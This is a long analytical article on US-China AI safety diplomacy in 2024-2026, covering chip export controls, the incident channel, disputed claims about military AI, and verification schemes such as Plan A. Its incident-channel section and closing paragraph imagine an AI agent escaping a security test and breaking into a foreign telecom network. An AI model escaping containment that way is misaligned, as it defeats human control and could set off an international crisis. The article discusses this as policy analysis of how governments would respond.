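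On December 2, 2024, sixteen days after Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China and added 140 companies to the Entity List. China retaliated the next day by banning sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It did not withdraw from the nuclear statement, and kept its retaliation to trade, where it could hurt American companies immediately.

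### Why there was no second round

Fudan University reports that the planned second round of AI talks was never put on the agenda after Trump returned to office in January 2025. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged Trump's team during the transition to continue the dialogue. He found the new administration "far more laissez-faire" about AI and not particularly interested.

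That explains the lapse after January 2025, but the Biden administration also held no further round in the eight months after Geneva. Chinese anger over chips may have made another round harder to arrange, though neither government said so. When China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan, it did so publicly. It made no similar announcement about the AI talks, so American indifference is the better-supported explanation for the long gap.

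The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank that wanted AI on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing, acknowledged that official dialogue with China had also drawn "appropriate skepticism" in the US, including from former officials.

### How Mythos changed the discussion

In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that Mythos and other leading models had uncovered flaws that experts had missed for decades. Such models can help owners repair their systems, but they can also help attackers break in. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that AI could be used for large-scale attacks on American banks.

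The release changed minds in Washington within weeks. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American and Chinese officials quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. A senior American official compared the channel to ones the two countries already had on other subjects.

Lizzi Lee wrote in DigiChina's forum on the summit that Chinese officials at first regarded the claims about Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful tools for cyberattacks and keep them from China, while Chinese telecoms networks, infrastructure and logistics remained exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to agree on rules about misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and communication in a crisis.

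This worry resembles the chip grievance, since in both cases an American decision about access leaves China at a disadvantage. But China can partly make up for missing Nvidia chips by buying from Huawei, whereas a Chinese bank attacked with a model like Mythos needs to know about its own security flaws before the attacker does. Paul Triolo suggested in the same forum that Washington consider letting China use such models for defence, and argued that the response to Mythos should include crisis channels and defensive cooperation as well as export controls.

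Lee also noted that China's interest in rules is limited because Beijing sees AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a chance to leap ahead. She expected it to pursue regulation and rapid deployment together.

The United States nevertheless changed its position more than China did. China had called for international cooperation on AI since 2023, while the second Trump administration had let the existing dialogue lapse. Mythos made the risk more concrete for the Chinese government and gave the US government a reason to resume talks.

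### What the leaders said in May 2026

During the Beijing summit, Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices. He said the aim was to keep "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists, from obtaining powerful models. On the flight home, Trump said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

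On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between the two governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors, and spoke of AI's contribution to "the progress of human civilization".

Bessent's aim conflicts somewhat with China's 2023 initiative, which called for open-source AI. A government can try to keep a closed model from criminals by regulating the company that runs it, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, as leading Chinese companies often do, no protocol can recall the copies. A serious agreement on non-state actors would have to specify which models are too dangerous to publish, and nothing the two governments have released does so.

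The United States was easing some chip restrictions while considering tighter ones. The Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, but a House committee had advanced a bill to bring allied controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. On the first day of the talks, Anthropic, whose product had helped restart the dialogue, published a paper arguing that Chinese developers could use gaps in the chip controls to come within months of American models. Its support for measures to slow China down was bound to encourage the Chinese suspicion that safety warnings were a pretext.

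American officials gave inconsistent answers about whether the summit had covered chips. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion", which does not rule out that they were discussed. Trump first said that the H200 "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". If Trump's second answer was right, the leaders discussed chips and AI safety on the same visit, but there is no evidence that they made one depend on the other.

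Fudan University called the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test" of both governments' sincerity in the AI talks. It also argued that China was unlikely to accept conditional approval of American chips in place of fair market access. Guo did not set such a test for the talks.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

By early September the agreed talks had not begun. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

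Disputes over technology were also growing. Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, wrote that a report about the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker had added to the uncertainty about the talks. The American accusations of distillation followed on September 8, but the two governments went ahead with the talks.

China and the United States held the new dialogue's first meeting during the trade consultations of September 20 to 23, according to a MOFCOM announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The meeting came two years and four months after the Geneva talks. Bessent and He Lifeng now oversee the discussion of AI risk along with tariffs and rare earths. China can therefore raise chips with Bessent in either the AI dialogue or the trade talks, which was less true when diplomats ran the AI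 talks.

Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement at their Washington summit. According to the list of outcomes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two governments would establish a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November 2026, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published the same two commitments, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

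The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Trump's term can cause confusion because his administration uses it for AI in general, while researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people.

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agent escaped from a security test and entered the network of a Chinese telecoms operator. The operator would see an intrusion from the United States, and Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick message could explain what had happened. A Tsinghua expert cited by the newsletter AI Safety in China has warned of this kind of misreading.

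For the message to arrive in time, the company would have to notice the escape and report it to Washington, and American officials would have to be willing to admit it to a rival. Beijing would have to believe them, even though a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. The September texts include no deadline for a warning and no requirements for its content. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added in mid-November that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

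In September, the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Chinese ministry listed this agreement separately from the AI commitments, so a military officer who receives a warning about an AI system may have to use two channels. It is unclear how the channels would work together.

Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account summarised by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public statements on the September talks contain no demand about chips.

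### Guardrails in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". These topics are more specific than the "risks and benefits" of the September texts, and the first resembles the testing that China had proposed in 2023. But they were US expectations and did not commit China to anything.

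BIS issued the remote-access rule six days later. Both Chinese ministries condemned it, but neither threatened to leave the AI talks.

The leaders met on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, BigGo Finance reports. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. His use of the term makes it hard to know whether he meant future systems or the AI that companies already sell.

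Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This warning is compatible with his guardrails if they are arrangements between governments, such as the incident channel, and the regulation he opposes is international rules for AI companies. That would leave little room for the stricter controls that the Chinese initiative proposed for riskier systems.

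*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), China's written account of the meeting, published by its embassy in Sierra Leone, covers AI only briefly. Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination, prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". In his reported remarks on trade, he asked both sides to address each other's concerns but did not mention the chip rule that MOFCOM had attacked two days before.

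### The claim about military decisions

On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go much further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but no written statement released after the talks includes it. Xi's general remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's claim but does not confirm it.

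The wording is also ambiguous. Some warships carry guns that detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor could not approve each shot in time. If "involved" means that an officer switches the gun on, the agreement would change very little, but if it means approving every shot, both navies would have to give up an important defence. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes the agreement as covering major military decisions, which would exclude the guns but leave open what counts as major. He notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

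The table separates what the governments have put in writing from what officials have only said.

| Subject | Governments' written accounts | Officials' spoken remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 2024 | Both: humans should control the decision to use them | |
| AI dialogue | Both: views on risks and benefits, next exchange by or in November 2026 | Bessent: testing before release, human judgment, keeping models from non-state actors |
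| Incident channel | Both: agreed, without definitions | Bessent: prompt warnings about serious incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | White House only | Trump and Bessent use it |
| Human control of AI in general | China, in Xi's words | Bessent: a subject for the dialogue |
| Guardrails | Not in China's lists or its account of Shenzhen | Trump: possible in May, reluctant in September, discussed in November |
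| Humans in all military decisions that use AI | Neither | Bessent: agreed in Shenzhen |

A detailed military agreement would be directly relevant to the chip dispute, because BIS has justified its controls since 2022 partly by China's use of AI in autonomous military systems. An unwritten promise with no agreed meaning gives Washington little reason to think that this risk has fallen, and gives Beijing nothing specific to cite when it argues that the controls are unnecessary.

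### The November round and the effect of the chip rule

The September texts included a promise of another exchange on AI in November. It was still upcoming on November 17, according to EconoTimes, and by early December there was no public report that it had taken place. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have served as the exchange, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. Alternatively, officials may have met privately or missed the date.

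The evidence suggests that the remote-access rule did not delay the dialogue. Xi called for closer coordination on AI after the rule was published, and China announced no suspension. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), a notice for an event on November 23, describes the two countries as moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel. Because the notice was written before the event, it is weak evidence of progress, but it suggests that Brookings knew of no breakdown.

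The rule may still affect the talks less visibly, because a Chinese official who believes Washington wants to hold back China's AI industry has less reason to reveal how Chinese developers test their models or where those models fail. The Tsinghua expert cited by AI Safety in China considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic because of such mistrust. She recommends narrow work on clearly shared risks, including exchanges on how to evaluate models, joint exercises and agreement on terminology. The incident channel fits that advice, since each government can benefit from a warning without trusting the other's wider intentions.

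Another risk is that the AI dialogue, as part of the trade consultations, could end if the trade truce lapses. The truce expires on January 10, 2027, and neither government has said whether the AI talks would continue without it.

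## Whether chip controls should be tied to AI safety agreements

There is no public record of the US or China offering to trade chip access for AI safety commitments. But experts in both countries disagree about whether the controls make dangerous AI less likely, and whether Washington should be willing to give up some of them for a safety agreement.

### Tighter controls as a route to an agreement

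Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, wants tighter controls partly because he wants a safety agreement later. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models, so it won't accept limits while it thinks it can catch up. He estimates that China is eight months behind and thinks that closing the gaps in the controls could extend this to 18 or 24 months. He thinks China would then welcome talks that put even modest limits on American models, and would keep its promises for fear that superior American AI would expose any cheating.

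McGuire says the hacking capability of AI models doubles every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead (two doublings) makes the leader's models four times as capable, and a 24-month lead (six doublings) makes them 64 times as capable. If the rate holds, the wider lead would threaten China far more than the present one does, which is why he expects it to change Beijing's mind.

A US lead in AI might also leave time for caution. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and both governments would hesitate to regulate, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the talks would be different if China were ahead. Beijing's interest in AI risk has grown since the release of Claude Mythos, an American model with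 capabilities China lacked, which gives this view some support.

China's record on nuclear weapons counts against this argument. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating from behind. McGuire himself reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions hastened the Soviet decline. A government that believes this might respond to a 24-month gap by spending or stealing more.

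McGuire's main historical example doesn't quite fit his proposal either. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. By his account, their nuclear talks had achieved nothing before the crisis. They agreed because it had frightened them both, not because of a widening American lead. McGuire sensibly rejects waiting for an AI equivalent, since the disaster might be too terrible, but that leaves his own route to an agreement without a precedent.

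The argument about time assumes that American companies would use a lead for testing, but they also compete with one another. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) points out that Washington has never said how large a lead it would need before relaxing the controls. Beijing therefore cannot tell what it would gain by cooperating. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that the United States needs a bigger lead before it can be careful. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, he said that it should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

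### How controls could get in the way of safety

Paul Triolo, an analyst who blamed both governments for overusing their control of supplies, thinks tighter controls would damage the talks. He criticised Anthropic's paper for publicly treating Chinese progress as a product of theft and loopholes, which he said "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces part of the problem to the belief that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins. People who believe this have little reason to help a rival avoid accidents.

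Chinese scholars make a similar case. Tsinghua University's security studies centre (CISS) has published a warning that a cycle of escalation could undermine the dialogue. Its examples, which show both countries at fault, include American officials considering extra security reviews of Chinese models, and a Chinese vulnerability database reporting what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao, the centre's deputy director, asks Washington to stop viewing every part of AI governance as technological containment.

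Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, went further and warned that the safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, according to a column in Jewish World Review. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Suspicion of the talks has some basis, because a common safety proposal is to limit the computing power used to train a model, which would affect a Chinese developer in much the same way as a chip control.

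Controls also give China a reason to build separate hardware. This matters for safety because the US government can attach conditions to sales of Nvidia chips and stop sales to buyers who break them, but it has much less control over data centres that use Huawei's Ascend chips.

Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the damage began in 2022. When the two debated the controls on the Council's podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he said that Washington could have worried mainly about terrorists and rogue states and recruited China to help keep AI from them. He argued that it gave up that help by making China the enemy. McGuire replied that the Biden administration had considered and rejected this approach because officials thought managing the technology jointly with China was far riskier than a large American lead,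 and did not expect China to cooperate in good faith.

Chip controls do not necessarily prevent safety talks. The two governments resumed their dialogue while the controls were in force, and China did not walk out over the remote-access rule. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* finds that joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration even as policy cooperation broke down.

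The controls may have done more harm to what officials discuss when they meet. American accounts of the 2024 Geneva meeting agree that Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the diplomats wanted the export controls lifted. McGuire thinks this shows that China was using safety talks to get chips. It could equally show that the controls had become such a large grievance that they crowded out everything else, and one meeting is too little evidence to tell which reading is right.

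### Talks that leave chips out

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that each government should make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does, while sharing warnings and testing methods. He calls this "AI safety in parallel" and treats binding agreements as a bonus. He says Washington should walk away if Chinese officials only want to bargain over chips.

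His reason is that safety is a changing problem that takes sustained effort, and a government that works on it only as a concession will do so half-heartedly. Suppose China agreed, in return for Nvidia chips, to test whether every large model could help someone make biological weapons. A developer that feared these weapons would have no reason to choose easy questions, but one that ran the test only to satisfy the deal might. An inspector could confirm that the developer had run the test, but would find it much harder to tell whether the questions were too easy.

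Sharing safety methods carries a risk, because a method that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave, but not exchange the prompts that draw out sensitive data.

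In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue for keeping chip controls separate from AI safety agreements. They reject trading chips for Chinese limits on open-source models, and they also tell Washington not to use the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. The second condition responds to Yuyuan Tantian's warning, but Beijing would have to believe that Washington would honor it.

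McGuire agrees that the talks should be about safety alone, but he would tighten the chip controls at the same time. Agreeing on the agenda therefore doesn't settle whether to keep, loosen or tighten the controls.

Separate talks can probably cover only a few subjects. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of official talks, and six participants in unofficial expert dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software, a better than even chance of productive talks. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll had only 13 respondents, found largely through Kimmel's own contacts, so it is little more than a record of experienced opinion. It does suggest that people who have taken part in official talks with China expect less from further talks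 than people who have not.

Such talks leave out some important issues, above all limits on open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss ways to make these models more secure but would not press China to restrict them, since almost all of China's models are open and Beijing would see the pressure as an attack on its industry. They may be right about Beijing's reaction, but leaving these models unrestricted would preserve the main way criminals could get a powerful one. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough.

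### Chips in exchange for safety

Mallaby supported the chip controls in January 2023. In 2026 he told The Wire China that loosening them could be a "sweetener" for an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though he would not drop them without getting something in return. Under the agreement, the American and Chinese governments would review powerful models before release, somewhat as American regulators review medicines, and developers would stop publishing the weights of such models. Mallaby thinks other countries would have to follow because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

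Mallaby reasons that the controls keep China only about six months behind, while an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos would be available to every criminal. His evidence that China might agree comes from about 30 conversations during an eight-day book tour, in which Chinese researchers and executives raised safety without prompting. He admits this was not a survey, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party has little interest in anything except going faster.

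Jack Goldsmith, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts the nuclear comparison. A bomb looks different from a power station, but the same AI model can repair a bank's network or break into it, so negotiators would struggle to define what a treaty forbids. Singer wants Washington to reject any "chips for safety" deal, as he says it did in 2024.

Analysts also disagree about how valuable the chips are. McGuire expects them to matter more each year as models need more computing power, in which case Washington would be giving up a growing advantage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers are adapting to hardware limits with more efficient methods. If so, China would concede little for the chips. Beijing has already kept out most of the H200s on offer, so a deal would have to include better chips, such as Nvidia's B300.

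In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) propose judging how many chips to sell China by whether the United States would keep its lead in total computing power, rather than by whether each chip is a generation old. For example, an offer of 170,000 B300s would equal about 600,000 H100s by total processing performance (TPP). Adding Huawei's expected 2026 output of 880,000 H100 equivalents would bring the total to 1.48 million, or about 6 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. By that measure, the sale would preserve the US lead. Whether Washington should make it depends on what China promised in return and whether anyone could verify that China kept its promises.

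Washington would also find its side of the exchange harder to reverse, because China would keep the chips for years but could stop testing models the following month. Washington could reduce this risk by delivering the chips in instalments, say 42,500 B300s a quarter, each after inspectors had reported. But Fudan University expects Beijing to refuse this kind of conditional approval.

### Plan A, a bargain worked out in detail

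In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo et al., July 2026), the two governments make a much larger deal. *AI 2040* calls the deal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world stops new training runs. Existing models probably keep running. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules.

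*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains those rules. Chip companies and factories may supply only licensed customers. Both countries move nearly all their AI chips into registered data centres, which auditors from the other country can inspect. New models must stay under a shared capability limit, which both governments raise at the same pace.

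| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up | Its lead, and sole control over who gets advanced chips | Secrecy about its data centres, and the chance to overtake |
| Gains | Sight of Chinese training, and time to make AI safe | An end to falling behind, and a part in auditing the chip supply |
| Opens to the other's auditors | Chip factories and data centres | Chip factories and data centres |

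The deal would partly address China's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction, since two governments would supervise the chip supply that BIS now tries to control alone. Third countries would still have little say. The deal would also seem to put Chinese auditors inside TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which Taipei would be unlikely to welcome.

The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, using sales records and the high electricity demand of large data centres. Missing 1.5 percent of Huawei's 2026 output alone would leave about 13,200 H100 equivalents undetected. At their full rated 8-bit speed, those could perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a model's weights, in about 44 days. The project argues that such a hidden programme would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the declared data centres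 would have so much more computing power. It therefore wants the deal to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

If China broke the ceiling inside a registered data centre, American auditors should notice, and Washington could stop chip deliveries and resume its own training. If China used hidden chips instead, the United States might not find out for years and would be relying on the estimate that the hidden programme was too small to matter. If Beijing expelled the auditors, both countries would start racing again from near equality, which would be worse for the United States than for China because the United States would have lost its lead. China faces the same dangers from American cheating, with the added worry that American companies have far more chips to hide.

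Alexander calls the arrangement "trustless", meaning that neither side can gain by cheating. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one or two years. Kimmel raises the more basic difficulty that Beijing may see proposals like Plan A as a covert attempt to contain it.

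### What a chip could report, and to whom

A government that wants to verify a limit on AI training needs to know where the chips are and how they are being used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), another proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China, would set limits on the total number of computing operations used in training and check compliance by tracking chips and verifying their use.

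A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. For example, a server in Singapore sends a coded question that only one particular chip can answer. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because that round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A fast answer shows that the chip is near where it should be, but a slow or missing answer could mean either that the chip has moved or that the network is bad.

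Supporters want location checks on chips mainly to stop smuggling. The campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* believes location checks could make smuggling negligible, and notes that Nvidia has reportedly already built the capability.

An inspector who knows the number and location of an owner's chips can also calculate the most computation they could have done. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s at full 8-bit speed can perform about 5 × 10^25 operations, which is too few to reach a limit of 10^26. They could reach it in 60 days, so the inspector would then need usage records to tell whether the chips had been training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. The inspector would also need to know whether the developer had brought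 in a partly trained model from another site.

These are the features that China fears. A chip that responds to coded queries from abroad has a channel to a foreign party, and a usage record can reveal a company's research plans. If the chip also stopped working when its licence lapsed, it would have a kill switch. The Chinese regulator that summoned Nvidia over the H20 had no evidence of any such device, but a chips-for-safety deal might require one. Researchers at Fudan University already expect that American officials could demand monitoring of chips for as long as they are in use, and cite the location checks in the Chip Security Act. They also write that even the US testing of H200s in transit has heightened Chinese concern about tampering.

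Unlike a backdoor, a verification feature is one the owner knows about and has agreed to, and the owner can examine what it sends. The Chip Security Act would not meet that standard for a Chinese buyer, because Congress would impose the checks and the information would go only to the United States. Plan A comes closer, since American data centres would be open to Chinese auditors on the same terms. Both governments would still have to examine the devices down to the hardware, and a company like Nvidia would be reluctant to show its designs to Chinese engineers.

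Any verification scheme built into Nvidia's chips will cover less of China's computing power as the country switches to Huawei's chips. By 2030, a location check on every Nvidia chip in China might miss most of that computing power. If Washington wants to use chips to help verify an agreement, it will eventually need Huawei's cooperation, and its warning against Huawei's Ascend chips did not encourage that.

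### Talks that stopped, and cooperation that continued

China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. It had also halted military, law enforcement and climate talks in 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to use a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

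Beijing was thus willing to stop talks about nuclear war and climate change, in which it had an obvious interest, to show anger about something else. It could also suspend an AI dialogue, or leave an incident channel unanswered when it was needed. The precedent applies better to a future dispute over Taiwan than to one over chips, because China treats Taiwan as part of its own territory and has usually kept talking while protesting against chip controls since 2022.

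American and Soviet officials had more success with weapon locks. Permissive action links prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. McGuire, who once worked on arms control with Russia, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that Washington quietly cooperated with the Russians on this technology despite their rivalry, because both wanted to keep their weapons from thieves and rogue officers.

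That case applies fairly well to methods for protecting model weights from theft, or for testing whether a model helps with bioweapons. Each side gains when the other uses them, and neither has to inspect the other. It applies less well to AI safety in general, because research that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product and a better weapon, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The case also does not support an exchange, since neither government needed a concession from the other to want the locks.

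### Safety talks inside a trade truce

The AI dialogue is now part of the trade consultations, and in September 2026 the expiring truce was at the top of their agenda, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Kimmel had advised leaving export controls to the economic channels so they would not disturb the safety talks, but leaving them there no longer keeps them separate from those talks.

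The arrangement has advantages because Bessent and He Lifeng can reach their presidents, which the diplomats in Geneva perhaps could not, and have other reasons to keep meeting. Bessent also presents cooperation on AI risk as compatible with hard competition, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). So the dialogue does not depend on the two countries being friendly.

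If safety commitments became part of the US-China trade truce, they might depend on negotiations over soybeans and rare earths. They would come up for renewal with everything else, and either government could demand more concessions for continuing them. A dispute about magnet licences could end a model-testing arrangement that both sides considered useful. The last extension of the truce was also for only two months, while Alexander expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one or two years to develop. At that pace, the governments would have to renew the deal six to twelve times before the first device was ready.

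A separate agreement could still break down over other disputes. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. But by then New START and its predecessor had lasted for decades, through many trade disputes. The United States and China could put at least the incident channel in its own agreement, with no expiry date and a promise to answer it even when trade talks have failed. Each would lose a little leverage, but they would have a working channel in the months after a truce collapsed, when an escaped AI agent would be easiest to mistake for an attack.
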